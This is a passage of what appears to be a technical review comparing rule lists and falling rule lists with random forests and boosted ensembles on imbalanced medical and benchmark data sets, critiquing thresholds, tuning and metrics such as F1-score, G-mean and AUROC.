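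The inputs were each patient's age, gender, and whether each of 4,146 drugs and conditions appeared in their earlier records. Letham and colleagues mined about 2,200 antecedents of one or two tests and set the prior to favour lists about as complex as CHADS2. The list below comes from one of five training folds. The last column is a rough estimate from the widths of the published 95% intervals.

| Rule | Condition | Stroke risk within a year | 95% interval | Patients (estimate) |
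|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If one side of the body is paralysed and the patient is over 60 | 58.9% | 53.8–63.8% | 370 |
| 2 | Else if the patient has had a cerebrovascular disorder | 47.8% | 44.8–50.7% | 1,100 |
| 3 | Else if the patient has had a "mini-stroke" | 23.8% | 19.5–28.4% | 350 |
| 4 | Else if a carotid artery is narrowed or blocked, without infarction | 15.8% | 12.2–19.6% | 370 |
| 5 | Else if the patient has had an altered state of consciousness and is over 60 | 16.0% | 12.2–20.2% | 320 |
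| 6 | Else if the patient is 70 or younger | 4.6% | 3.9–5.4% | 3,000 |
| 7 | Else | 8.7% | 7.9–9.6% | 4,200 |

Rules 1 and 2 cover about 15% of the patients and about half of the strokes. A doctor who considers a missed stroke as bad as nine false alarms would act on rules 1 to 5 and find roughly 65% of the strokes. The remaining strokes are among the patients in the last two rows, whom the list separates only by age.

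Letham and colleagues measured AUROC by five-fold cross-validation, for all patients and then for women and men separately.

| Model | All 12,586 patients | 8,368 women | 4,218 men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rule list | 0.756 | 0.747 | 0.738 |
| Average of many rule lists | 0.775 | 0.765 | 0.778 |
| Random forest | 0.774 | 0.764 | 0.773 |
| Logistic regression | 0.767 | 0.755 | 0.739 |
| Support vector machine | 0.753 | 0.739 | 0.753 |
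| CHADS2 | 0.721 | 0.717 | 0.730 |
| CART | 0.704 | 0.704 | 0.581 |
| C5.0 | 0.704 | 0.707 | 0.539 |

"Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis" describes its single rule list as not substantially worse than a random forest. That seems fair for all patients, where the list achieves about two thirds of the forest's improvement in AUC over the CHADS2 stroke score. But among men it achieves less than a fifth. The male data set is a third of the size of the full one, so each rule probably rests on fewer strokes.

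Averaging many lists closes the gap completely. The forest's lead on these data therefore comes from the limits of using a single short list, which has few distinct scores and errors that aren't averaged out, rather than from patterns that if-then rules can't express.

The comparison with CHADS2 probably favors the list. Researchers developed CHADS2 on 1,733 other patients, whereas the study fitted and tested the list on patients from a single database. The study also drew ROC curves only for the list and two clinical scores, so a reader can't see whether the forest's advantage lies near the thresholds doctors would use. Requiring a full year of records after diagnosis probably removed patients who died within that year, including those killed by a stroke.

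### Readmission to hospital

Wang and Rudin tested their falling rule lists on preliminary records from a large US hospital, covering 7,944 patients with no history of readmission. The task was to predict which patients would return within 30 days, using 33 inputs available before discharge, such as bed sores, frailty and missed appointments. The printed list implies that about 750 patients, or 9.5%, came back.

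Its first rule covers 770 patients with bed sores who had missed appointments, and 33% of them returned. At the bottom are 3,031 patients with a readmission risk of 0.9%. The counts show what a hospital would get by following up the patients covered by the rules down to a given point:

| Rules whose patients the hospital follows up | Patients | Share of readmissions found | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
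| 1 to 3 | 1,385 | 56% | 13% |
| 1 to 6 | 2,461 | 80% | 26% |
| 1 to 8 (all but the "else") | 4,913 | 96% | 58% |

These figures come from the training data, but the list's cross-validated AUROC was also good. Wang and Rudin ran the same comparison on four public data sets, which gave less favourable results:

| Data set | Falling rule list | Random forest | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | CART |
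|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Mammography | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Breast cancer | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Cars | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Spam | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

On the readmission data, the list and the forest are indistinguishable, since the scores varied by 0.02 to 0.03 between folds. But some of the competing methods look badly set up. CART ranked patients barely better than chance on data where a few simple rules reached 0.80, and Wang and Rudin could not explain the support vector machine's poor result. They tuned the support vector machine and the logistic regression but mention no tuning of the forest. They did not tune their own lists either.

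The forest beat the list on all four public data sets, by 0.01 to 0.06. Those results are weak evidence about performance on rare outcomes. In the mammography data, for example, 46% of the tumours were malignant.

Both 2015 studies are dated because neither included gradient boosting, and the algorithms for fitting rule lists have since changed. Babbar and colleagues point out that existing methods for falling rule lists, including the 2015 one, cannot guarantee finding the best list. A better search might therefore have raised the lists' scores, and a tuned boosted ensemble might have given them a higher score to match.

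### Clinical rules written by a language model

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, replaced the usual search over mined antecedents with a large language model that writes the rules as a short Python program. Their method, MHL, works in four steps:

1. Ordinary statistics summarise how each input relates to the outcome in the training data.
2. The language model suggests a medical rationale and a cutoff for each input, using only the names of the inputs and a description of the task.
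3. The model writes a first program from both kinds of evidence. It then revises the program repeatedly, each time seeing examples of the training cases that the program got wrong.
4. The program with the best scores on a separate validation set becomes the final classifier.

The language model takes no part in the predictions. The program may be nested if-then rules or a points score, so it is a broader kind of model than a rule list.

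The researchers tested MHL on predicting depression from blood measurements in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and on a private critical care database called CCID. To imitate class imbalance, they varied the training data from 50 positives per negative to 50 negatives per positive, but kept the validation and test sets balanced. The test sets totaled 1,500 positives and 1,500 negatives over three random seeds.

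With 50 negatives per positive in training, the results were:

| Data set and training cases | MHL: true positive rate | MHL: false positive rate | MHL: accuracy | XGBoost: true positive rate | XGBoost: false positive rate | XGBoost: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank, 1,000 | 37.7% | 25.1% | 56.3% | 0.1% | 0% | 50.0% |
| UK Biobank, 3,000 | 97.9% | 97.1% | 50.4% | 0% | 0% | 50.0% |
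| CCID, 1,000 | 76.0% | 41.1% | 67.5% | 1.5% | 0% | 50.8% |
| CCID, 3,000 | 60.9% | 18.9% | 71.0% | 3.5% | 0.3% | 51.6% |

None of the ten baselines exceeded 57% accuracy in any of these four settings. On CCID, MHL looks far better than everything else.

Most of that advantage probably comes from the threshold. Xu and colleagues gave the baselines no class weights and a threshold of 0.5. But a model trained with 50 negatives per positive needs a threshold of about 0.02 when it is used on balanced data where both kinds of error matter equally. At 0.5, XGBoost flags only patients whose risk would be at least 98% under a well-calibrated model trained on balanced data. A forest or boosted ensemble could rank the patients well and still score poorly at this threshold. Xu and colleagues don't report AUROC, so we can't tell how well the baselines ranked the patients.

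MHL also had two advantages over the baselines, whose threshold was fixed. At this ratio, the 1,000 training cases included only about 20 positives, but the balanced validation set held 500 more, and MHL used that set to choose its final program. The language model was also instructed at each revision not to predict almost all positives or almost all negatives. Choosing the baselines' thresholds on the same validation set would have been simple and would have made the comparison much fairer.

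Even with the wrong threshold, the baselines improved quickly as the imbalance decreased. On CCID with 3,000 training cases and ten negatives per positive, six of the ten baselines were more accurate than MHL. MHL reached 61.0% and XGBoost 63.2%.

MHL itself failed on UK Biobank with 3,000 training cases. When trained with 50 negatives per positive, its programs labelled 2,926 of the 3,000 test cases positive. With five negatives per positive, their accuracy was 49.8%, slightly worse than chance. The F1-score obscures this failure because always answering "yes" on a balanced test set scores 0.667, and the programs trained with 50 negatives per positive scored 0.664. When Xu and colleagues trained MHL on balanced samples of 10 to 3,000 UK Biobank cases, its F1-score never rose above 0.623, which is lower than the score for always answering "yes".

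The CORELS results from the skewed samples are not useful as evidence about rule lists. With 50 *positives* per negative in training, the reported lists labelled every test case negative. A list with the best training accuracy cannot do that, because labelling every case positive would be wrong in only 2% of the training cases. Those runs probably failed and returned a default answer.

### Where boosted trees clearly win

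The same study's comparison is cleaner on balanced training data, because a threshold of 0.5 is then appropriate. The table shows test accuracy with the largest training sets, which had 3,000 cases for UK Biobank and CCID. The last row is a sepsis-related task with 1,000 training cases from MIMIC, a public database of intensive-care patients.

| Data set | XGBoost | LightGBM | CORELS | MHL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
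| UK Biobank (depression) | 67.1% | 68.8% | 59.8% | 56.1% |
| CCID (critical care) | 75.2% | 74.9% | 71.3% | 70.5% |
| MIMIC (intensive care) | 66.9% | 65.8% | – | 59.3% |

On UK Biobank, the CORELS list made 90 more errors per 1,000 people than LightGBM, even though CORELS searches for the most accurate list that its candidate rules and length penalty allow. A likely reason is that depression is only weakly associated with many different blood measurements, and a short list cannot combine them as an ensemble can. The gap is less than half as large on CCID, where a few strong signs of severe illness may provide most of the information.

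The loss from using a rule list may depend on the amount of data. With 100 UK Biobank cases, CORELS had an accuracy of 57.0% and LightGBM 56.2%. From 100 to 3,000 cases, LightGBM's accuracy rose by 12.6 points and CORELS's by 2.8. Many clinical studies of rare outcomes have only a few hundred positive cases, which may be too few for an ensemble to outperform a rule list.

These samples are still balanced, because Xu and colleagues selected them that way. In a real screening programme, most people would not have depression, and missed cases and false alarms would have different consequences. The accuracies show that the ensembles extract more information from the blood measurements, but not how many more cases a clinic would find at its own threshold.

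### Deaths in intensive care

Babbar and colleagues used MIMIC-III, a version of the same public database, to predict which intensive-care patients would die. The inputs were the worst values recorded in each patient's first 24 hours. They fitted falling trees, which can branch but still place higher-risk leaves closer to the root along every path.

The most informative result for rule lists comes from one setting of their algorithm, which returned all falling trees up to four tests deep whose penalised loss was within 5% of the best. One of these was a plain rule list. The loss included a small penalty for branching, which slightly favoured the list, but the result still suggests that a list performed nearly as well on these data as a falling tree of the same depth.

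The paper's main experiments compare readable models with one another, not with forests or boosted trees, so they do not show how close either form comes to an ensemble. The objective also counts a missed death and a false alarm as equal errors, which is a poor match for intensive care. Every leaf in that setting had to cover at least 4% of the patients, so a smaller group at extreme risk could not have its own leaf.

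### Few data sets, tested close to home

Only two of these studies compare a rule list with an ensemble at the outcome's natural frequency, which is 14% for stroke and about 9.5% for readmission. Neither outcome is very rare, and neither study includes boosted trees. The more extreme class ratios in the MHL study are artificial, and most of its baselines used the wrong threshold at those ratios.

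All four studies also come from the people who invented the method being tested, and Cynthia Rudin is an author of three of them. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the published tables include several cases where the inventors' own models did worse. But inventors know how to get the best results from their own method, have less reason to spend weeks on a competitor's, and choose the data sets for the comparison. Five or six clinical data sets chosen this way cannot show how often a rule list would match an ensemble on a new one.

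The reported comparisons between lists and ensembles also test models on patients from the same source as the training data. Another hospital or insurer may record diagnoses differently, and it isn't obvious which kind of model would lose more accuracy. In the stroke list, rule 2 accounts for more than a third of the strokes and depends on a single diagnosis, cerebrovascular disorder. If another insurer rarely used that code, the list would lose the rule that covers the most strokes. A forest could partly make up for the missing code with other drugs and conditions, but a doctor could spot the problem much more easily in the list.

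## Benchmarks on imbalanced data sets

Researchers who test methods on dozens of data sets have less room to pick favourable ones. Several benchmarks of this kind exist for imbalanced classes, but none includes a falling rule list. The closest models they include are rule sets, single decision trees and, in one study, a Bayesian rule list.

### Boxes around the positives

*Box Drawings for Learning with Imbalanced Data* (Goh and Rudin, 2014) describes the rare class with a few boxes. A box is a range for each input, and the classifier labels a case positive if it falls inside at least one box. This gives a rule set with one rule per box, though the rules can be long. One box that picks out a type of window glass has conditions on seven measurements, while the rules in the bank's list have at most two tests.

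Their first algorithm, Exact Boxes, uses a mixed-integer program. It maximises the number of positives inside the boxes plus c times the number of negatives outside them, minus a penalty per box. This is the weighted loss with w = 1/c. Exact Boxes is slow, so they also wrote an approximation, Fast Boxes:

1. Group the positives into clusters, ignoring the negatives, and draw the tightest box around each cluster.
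2. For each side of each box, select the cases that should influence its position.
3. Move the side to the position that minimises a smooth loss in which each negative has weight c. A formula gives this position directly.
4. Push the side outwards until it almost reaches the next negative.

The clustering step is cheap when positives are rare, but it works well only if the positives do form clusters.

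Goh and Rudin used 37 data sets with 1.7 to 129 negatives per positive. About ten were simulated, and eight were versions of one collection of yeast proteins. They report that Fast Boxes was "often (but not always)" among the best of nine methods. It ranked near the bottom on nearly balanced data and near the top on the most imbalanced. Four of the real data sets show the range:

| Data set | Negatives per positive | Fast Boxes | Exact Boxes | CART | Random forest | AdaBoost |
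|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima (diabetes) | 1.9 | 0.730 | – | 0.774 | 0.694 | 0.681 |
| Wisconsin (breast cancer) | 1.9 | 0.805 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.961 |
| Ecoli01 (proteins) | 1.9 | 0.943 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.983 |
| Yeast5 (proteins) | 32.7 | 0.977 | – | 0.920 | 0.806 | 0.831 |

The scores are areas under cost-swept ROC curves, with one operating point for each of ten values of w from 1 to 10. This design probably lowered the ensembles' scores. Class weights hardly change the votes of fully grown trees, so a forest's ten points may have nearly coincided. A curve with only one point between its ends has an area of (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, however well the model ranks the cases. On Pima, the forest scored 0.694 and logistic regression scored 0.859. A single point with a TPR of 55% and an FPR of 16% would give about the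 forest's score.

The largest weight, w = 10, is also too low for the rarest classes. It gives a threshold of 0.09, which very few cases would reach in the data set with 129 negatives per positive. In every run on that data set, the tree algorithm C5.0 returned a model that always predicts one class. CART did so in 43% of runs and Fast Boxes in 35%.

Exact Boxes was among the top performers on five of the eight data sets where Goh and Rudin ran it. That is a good result for such a restricted model, but none of the eight had more than three negatives per positive.

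### A rule list against a forest on eight data sets

LIBRE is a later rule learner for imbalanced data. Mita, Papotti and colleagues (2019) compared it with random forests and with the Bayesian rule lists of Yang and colleagues, so theirs is one of the few studies that include a real rule list.

LIBRE trains up to 50 small learners, each on at most five randomly chosen features. A learner takes one positive case and builds a rule that describes it exactly. It then drops conditions one at a time, as long as the rule still covers no negatives, and moves on to a positive that no rule covers yet. Starting from single cases helps when there are few positives, because a learner that starts from general rules can easily miss a small group. LIBRE pools the rules of all its learners and keeps a small subset that covers many positives and few negatives. Although training uses an ensemble, the final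 model is an ordinary rule set.

The table gives F1-scores from five-fold cross-validation on the eight data sets where the forest ran. SAP-Clean contains alarms from SAP's monitoring of database systems. The third column is the F1-score for labelling every case positive, which is 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of positives.

| Data set | Positives | Always "yes" | Random forest | Rule list | LIBRE | Rules in the list | Rules in LIBRE |
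|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 23% | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 71 | 14 |
| Australian | 44% | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 6 | 2 |
| Bank | 12% | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 61 | 15 |
| ILPD | 28% | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 5 | 4 |
| Liver | 51% | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 4 | 3 |
| Pima | 35% | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 8 | 2 |
| Transfusion | 24% | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 4 | 1 |
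| SAP-Clean | 1% | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 48 | 13 |

The rule list came within 0.04 of the forest on six of the eight data sets. On the three largest, it needed 48 to 71 rules, too many to apply by hand. It failed on ILPD and Transfusion, where the forest did no better than always predicting "yes".

Those two failures are probably due in part to the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, a model labels a group positive only if most of its members are. Mita and colleagues tuned the forest's size and depth but no class weight or threshold, and the Bayesian lists do not take a weight either. They did tune how much LIBRE weights a caught positive relative to a caught negative. On ILPD, about half the cases LIBRE's rules caught were negative, which is acceptable for the F1-score, but a method that needs a clear majority of positives could not use such rules. A lower cutoff for the forest and the list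 would probably have removed much of LIBRE's lead.

The SAP data are the only ones in the table with very rare positives. When Mita and colleagues limited LIBRE to three rules, its F1-score on these data fell from 0.95 to 0.72, well below the random forest's 0.93. The limit did not lower its scores on Pima and Transfusion, because LIBRE was already using fewer than three rules there.

### Forty-one methods on 34 data sets

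Both of those studies come from the inventors of the method under test, and neither includes gradient boosting. TILBench, Liu and Luo's 2026 benchmark, is much larger. Its 34 binary data sets have between 336 and 284,807 cases and between 1.9 and 578 negatives per positive. For each data set, they held out 20% of the cases for testing and a tenth of the rest for tuning. They gave every method 20 tuning trials and repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds.

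The table shows average scores in percent and each method's rank among the 41. SelfPacedEnsemble and UnderBagging both combine trees trained on subsets of the negatives. UnderBagging picks the negatives at random, while SelfPacedEnsemble picks them based on how badly the earlier trees classify them.

| Method | F1-score | Rank | G-mean | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree, class-weighted | 61.35 | 29 | 84.40 | 16 |
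| Random forest, class-weighted | 67.83 | 16 | 82.73 | 20 |
| XGBoost, class-weighted | 69.90 | 10 | 86.22 | 7 |
| XGBoost, unweighted | 60.92 | 31 | 67.17 | 39 |
| SelfPacedEnsemble (best F1-score) | 73.88 | 1 | 85.97 | 8 |
| UnderBagging (best G-mean) | 61.55 | 28 | 89.32 | 1 |

When both models have class weights, XGBoost beats the single tree on imbalanced data by 8.6 points on the F1-score and 1.8 on the G-mean. The tree looks better if only the first and fourth rows are compared, because the tree had class weights and XGBoost did not.

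The tree's results compared with the forest's are harder to interpret, because the tree is 6.5 points lower on the F1-score but 1.7 points higher on the G-mean.

### Why the F1-score and the G-mean disagree

The G-mean measures false positives relative to the number of negatives, while the F1-score measures them relative to the number of true positives. When negatives are plentiful, a few hundred false positives can be a small share of the negatives and still far outnumber the true positives.

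Suppose a data set has 100 positives and 2,000 negatives. A tree finds 80 of the positives with 200 false alarms, while a forest finds 70 with 40 false alarms.

| Model | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision | F1-score | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 80% | 10% | 29% | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Forest | 70% | 2% | 64% | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The tree has a higher G-mean than the forest but a far lower F1-score, much as in TILBench. (Liu and Luo average the F1-score over both classes, which would give 0.68 for the tree and 0.82 for the forest here.) If the data set had only 100 negatives and the rates stayed the same, the tree would raise 10 false alarms and the forest 2. The G-means would not change, but the tree would also have the higher F1-score, at 0.84 against 0.81.

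Neither score is enough to choose between the models, because the choice depends on how much worse a missed positive is than a false alarm. If a missed positive counts as much as w false alarms, the tree's weighted loss is 20w + 200 and the forest's is 30w + 40, so the tree is better only if w is above 16. The G-mean favours the tree because it gives missed positives a large weight. With two classes, the formula Liu and Luo give for the G-mean, which averages over the classes, reduces to balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of positives and of negatives that a model gets right. Ranking models by balanced accuracy is the same as ranking them by weighted loss with w equal to the number of negatives per positive.

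A single tree is therefore most competitive in TILBench when missed positives are penalized very heavily, but even then UnderBagging leads it by 4.9 points. If the published scores follow the formula, UnderBagging's weighted loss at this w is about a third lower than the tree's.

The forest's loss to the tree on the G-mean is also weak evidence about forests in general. TILBench also includes a balanced random forest, which trains each tree on equal numbers of positives and negatives. It scored 88.34 on the G-mean, 3.9 points above the single tree, and 57.07 on the F1-score, 4.3 points below it. So one kind of forest beats the tree on the F1-score and another beats it on the G-mean. The most likely explanation is that the two forests label different numbers of cases positive. Comparing the models across a range of thresholds would have shown whether either forest beats the tree both when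 few cases are labeled positive and when many are, but Liu and Luo report scores at only one threshold per model.

### How far a tree can stand in for a list

TILBench includes no rule lists. The single tree is the closest model to one, but the two may not be very similar. Liu and Luo allowed depths from 2 to 10, with as few as one case per leaf, and do not report which depths the tuning chose. A tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves. In the LIBRE study, which allowed deeper trees, the trees averaged 545 leaves on the bank data.

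An algorithm that searches for the best rule list at a given w could still do better than the benchmark's tree with far fewer rules. A list of five rules with two tests each is equivalent to some tree of depth 10 or less, but a greedy tree algorithm may never find that tree. The list could also do worse if the benchmark tree's extra leaves catch real patterns, and we can't tell from TILBench which would happen.

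Tuning adds noise to these results. One of the smaller data sets, on *E. coli* proteins, has about 35 positives. After setting aside the test and training cases, about three positives are left for choosing among 20 settings. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *CLIMB*, a benchmark of 29 methods for imbalanced data, that tuning on a single small validation set often led to worse settings than the defaults, so they switched to five-fold validation.

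### How the gap changes with imbalance

CLIMB covers 73 data sets, at least a dozen of which also appear in TILBench. Every method in it uses either a single decision tree or an ensemble of 100, so the benchmark directly tests what combining trees adds. Liu and colleagues grouped the data sets by imbalance ratio. For data sets with more than two classes, this ratio compares the largest class with the smallest. The scores are averages in percent.

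| Negatives per positive | Data sets | F1: single tree | F1: SelfPacedEnsemble | F1: balanced forest | Balanced accuracy: single tree | Balanced accuracy: SelfPacedEnsemble | Balanced accuracy: balanced forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 28 | 72.0 | 77.9 | 76.7 | 72.1 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
| 5 to 10 | 24 | 74.7 | 79.7 | 76.7 | 74.7 | 82.1 | 83.1 |
| 10 to 50 | 15 | 61.6 | 65.5 | 59.7 | 61.8 | 70.7 | 72.2 |
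| Over 50 | 6 | 74.0 | 74.7 | 56.3 | 74.6 | 85.9 | 88.0 |

As imbalance grows, SelfPacedEnsemble's lead over the single tree shrinks from 5.9 points to 0.7 on the F1-score but widens from 6.4 to 11.3 on balanced accuracy. Depending on the score, a researcher could argue that ensembles stop mattering when positives are very rare or that they matter most then. The last row covers only six data sets, so both trends are uncertain. On the area under the precision-recall curve, SelfPacedEnsemble leads by 8 to 15 points in every group.

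Class weights changed the single tree's F1-score and balanced accuracy by at most 1.5 points in any group. This would be expected if the trees were fully grown, and the tuning settings Liu and colleagues list include no depth limit. Many of the ensembles had 100 tuning trials, while the plain and class-weighted trees had none. The single tree in CLIMB is therefore a weak and unreadable baseline, and a pruned tree or a short rule list could come closer to the ensembles.

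Liu and colleagues also favoured the ensembles by dropping every data set that a single tree could classify almost perfectly, since a simple model would have been enough for those. The lead author's invention of SelfPacedEnsemble is another possible source of bias, but TILBench, which comes from a different team, ranks the method first on the F1-score, so its good results in CLIMB do not depend on who ran the test.

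CLIMB also roughly tests the argument that noise helps simple models. Liu and colleagues swapped labels at random, for example giving 10% of the minority cases another label and giving the minority label to an equal number of other cases. The ensembles' relative gains over the single tree mostly stayed the same, though under the Rashomon argument the gap should have narrowed. But a fully grown tree fits the noise, so this experiment is a poor test of how noise would affect a six-rule list.

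### Rules taken from a forest

Another approach is to train an ensemble and keep only a few of its rules. *SR4-Fit* (Krishnan and Hougen, 2026) grows a random forest and turns the paths through its trees into yes-or-no rules. It then fits a logistic regression on these rules and the original inputs, with a penalty that removes most of them. The result is a weighted sum of rules, as in RuleFit, rather than a rule list.

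The main test of SR4-Fit was on elections to the US House of Representatives, where it narrowly beat a random forest. With a small set of inputs, the forest predicted the winner correctly in 99.46% of districts and SR4-Fit in 99.90%. With the party that won last time as an extra input, the figures were 99.20% and 99.77%. These results don't show how well SR4-Fit handles rare classes, because both parties win many seats. The inputs include the percentages of registered Democrats and Republicans in each district. Registration alone should not predict winners this well, since turnout and independent voters matter too, so the percentages may be closer to vote shares. If so, a rule with one or two cutoffs would be enough to predict the winner.

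Three of the six other data sets are imbalanced: *E. coli* proteins, yeast proteins and blocks of printed pages. For these, Krishnan and Hougen put most of the scores in a supplement and describe the results in words. SR4-Fit was slightly behind the random forest on the yeast data. They cite the forest's 90.88% accuracy on the *E. coli* data as an example of its occasional strength.

They also chose SR4-Fit's settings by accuracy, which is a poor guide when about 90% of the page blocks belong to a single type.

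## Benchmarks on general tabular data

Benchmarks on class imbalance mostly omit rule lists. Three studies from 2026 test rule lists, or close relatives, on dozens of ordinary data sets. They show more broadly how well readable models perform, but their data sets were not chosen for having rare classes.

### Seven readable classifiers

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared seven readable classifiers on 79 binary data sets:

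- logistic regression
- naive Bayes, which treats each input as a separate piece of evidence
- nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of similar training cases
- greedy decision trees up to six tests deep
- the provably optimal trees of GOSDT
- the explainable boosting machine (EBM)
- IGANN, a neural network that also adds up one curve per input

The study included no rule lists, random forests or boosted trees, so it can't show how much performance a readable model loses. It does test whether a user can predict which readable model will perform best.

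Billa and colleagues tuned every model for the F1-score, with up to 50 trials. The EBM had a slight lead, naive Bayes did poorly on most data sets, and the other five overlapped too much to rank. The pattern was the same under the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities.

They then described each data set by properties such as size, number of inputs, class overlap and class balance, and trained a random forest on these descriptions to predict how far apart two classifiers would score. For most pairs of classifiers, its predictions were no better than always guessing the average difference. Splitting the data sets into a more balanced and a less balanced half also revealed no pattern.

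That last result is weak evidence about rare classes, because splitting the data sets into halves can put one with 20% positives in the same group as one with 1%. The best and worst models often differed noticeably on the same data set, but the best model changed from one data set to the next. Billa and colleagues therefore advise users to train several models and compare them.

GOSDT's scores varied with class balance more than the other classifiers' did. A likely reason is the study's penalty of at least 0.01 per leaf, which meant that an extra leaf had to remove errors on at least 1% of all cases. On Chen and Rudin's bank data, the most useful single split separates the clients with whom the previous campaign succeeded. It removes about 450 errors among 45,211 clients, just under 1%. Even with the mildest penalty in the study, the optimal tree for the bank data would therefore probably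 be a single leaf that always predicts "no", with an F1-score of 0.

The settings Billa and colleagues tuned do not include GOSDT's option to optimise the F-score. Greedy trees scored slightly higher than GOSDT on average. GOSDT's trees were much smaller but took about 100 times as long to train.

### Rule lists beside ensembles

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention*, tested two rule-list methods, SamRuLe and NeuRules, and two kinds of tree ensemble on the same 30 data sets, 18 of them binary. SamRuLe fits a list to a random sample of the data, and NeuRules learns the cutoffs, the rules and their order together by gradient descent.

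FERL, the paper's own method, grows a tree with soft cutoffs. A case near a cutoff belongs partly to both branches, and the prediction combines evidence from every leaf the case partly reaches. The compact version has at most 15 rules and describes inputs as "low", "medium" or "high". The deep version can have well over 100 rules. FIGS, another competitor, sums the outputs of several small trees.

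| Method | Average accuracy | Average number of rules or leaves | Error averaged over confidence levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SamRuLe (rule list) | 70.5% | 15 | 20.1% |
| NeuRules (rule list) | 79.3% | 19 | 14.1% |
| FERL, compact | 77.8% | 6 | 17.3% |
| FERL, deep | 83.2% | 143 | 9.2% |
| CART | 79.8% | 175 | 19.9% |
| FIGS | 80.6% | 28 | 15.2% |
| Logistic regression | 81.1% | – | 10.6% |
| Gradient boosting | 85.6% | – | 6.6% |
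| Random forest | 86.6% | – | 6.3% |

The better rule list had an error rate of 20.7%, against 13.4% for the forest, so it made about 50% more errors. It did as well as a CART tree with nine times as many leaves, which is impressive, but CART is a weak baseline here. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez call the gap between their best rule model and the ensembles significant, but their statistical tests cover only the thirteen interpretable methods.

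SamRuLe's result is harder to trust because Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez wrote their own implementation of it, and because the method is meant for very large data sets, while the largest here has 19,020 cases. Twelve of the data sets have between three and eleven classes, which is difficult for any short list. But shortness alone can't explain the result, because the compact FERL tree has six rules on average and was 7 points more accurate than SamRuLe.

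The last column of the table measures how well each model's confidence indicates which of its predictions to trust. It averages the error rates among the most confident 1% of cases, the most confident 2%, and so on up to all of them. The forest's overall error is 13.4%, but its average is 6.3%, less than half. NeuRules goes from 20.7% to 14.1%, a drop of only a third, likely because the list produces few distinct scores. The difference matters to a user who wants to automate the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to a person.

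Two artificial data sets support the theory about votes. In "twonorm", each of 20 inputs carries a little information about the class, and the best classifier adds them all up. Logistic regression classified 97.7% of these cases correctly and FIGS 93.5%, but the deep FERL tree got only 85.8%. In "banana", two inputs form interlocking crescents. Logistic regression got only 57.1% of these cases right, barely better than guessing, while the deep FERL tree got 89.8%. Rules do well when a few inputs interact and badly when many inputs each contribute a little. Across all 30 data sets, FERL's advantage over logistic regression tended to shrink as the number of inputs grew.

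These results give little evidence about performance on rare classes, because the benchmark doesn't include F1-scores or true positive rates. Its heart-scan data set is probably the most imbalanced of the binary ones, with 212 abnormal scans among 267. Labeling every scan abnormal would give an accuracy of 79.4%, which is higher than that of the deep FERL tree (75.7%), logistic regression (76.8%) or FIGS (71.5%).

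### What a single path costs

A falling rule list must have a single path as well as a falling order, so one answer to each question ends the search. Babbar and colleagues relaxed the single-path restriction but kept the falling order, and their results give the clearest evidence of how much the list format itself reduces performance.

In these falling trees, when one answer to a question leads to a leaf and the other leads to more questions, the leaf's share of positives must be at least as high as that of every leaf below the other answer. When both answers lead to leaves, either leaf can have the higher share.

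The algorithm minimises the error rate plus a penalty μ for every question where both answers lead to more questions. With μ = 0.01, an extra branch has to remove errors on at least 1% of the training cases, unless it is needed to satisfy the falling order. With μ = 1, the penalty outweighs any reduction in errors from branching, so the result is a falling rule list with one condition per rule. These lists are more limited than Chen and Rudin's, which allowed two conditions per rule. Every leaf had to hold at least 5% of the cases.

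Babbar and colleagues compared the two settings on 21 data sets. Each figure below is the average test result over all the near-optimal models the algorithm found.

| Data set | Error: lists | Error: trees | Positives missed: lists | Positives missed: trees | Conditions checked per positive: lists | Conditions checked per positive: trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.290 | 0.204 | 8.9% | 20.6% | 2.39 | 3.39 |
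| Cars | 0.376 | 0.141 | 0% | 0% | 1.07 | 2.09 |
| Heart disease | 0.272 | 0.190 | 26.3% | 18.6% | 1.85 | 3.49 |
| FICO (credit) | 0.312 | 0.292 | 10.3% | 16.1% | 2.15 | 2.73 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.349 | 0.331 | 36.0% | 37.9% | 3.08 | 2.98 |
| Spam | 0.126 | 0.105 | 17.8% | 18.9% | 2.43 | 3.17 |
| Restaurant coupons | 0.298 | 0.298 | 24.9% | 25.0% | 1.55 | 1.65 |

The trees had lower error on 18 of the 21 data sets, the rule lists had lower error on two, and they tied on one. The median gap in error was 0.021, but it was 0.08 or more on six data sets. Each missed a smaller share of positives than the other on ten data sets. The lists reached a decision about positive cases in fewer steps on all but one data set.

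### Why the Adult error looks so bad

In the Adult row, the rule lists' error of 0.290 is puzzling, because the algorithm supposedly chose them to minimise error. Always answering "no" would have an error of about 0.24, since about 24% of the people in those data are positives.

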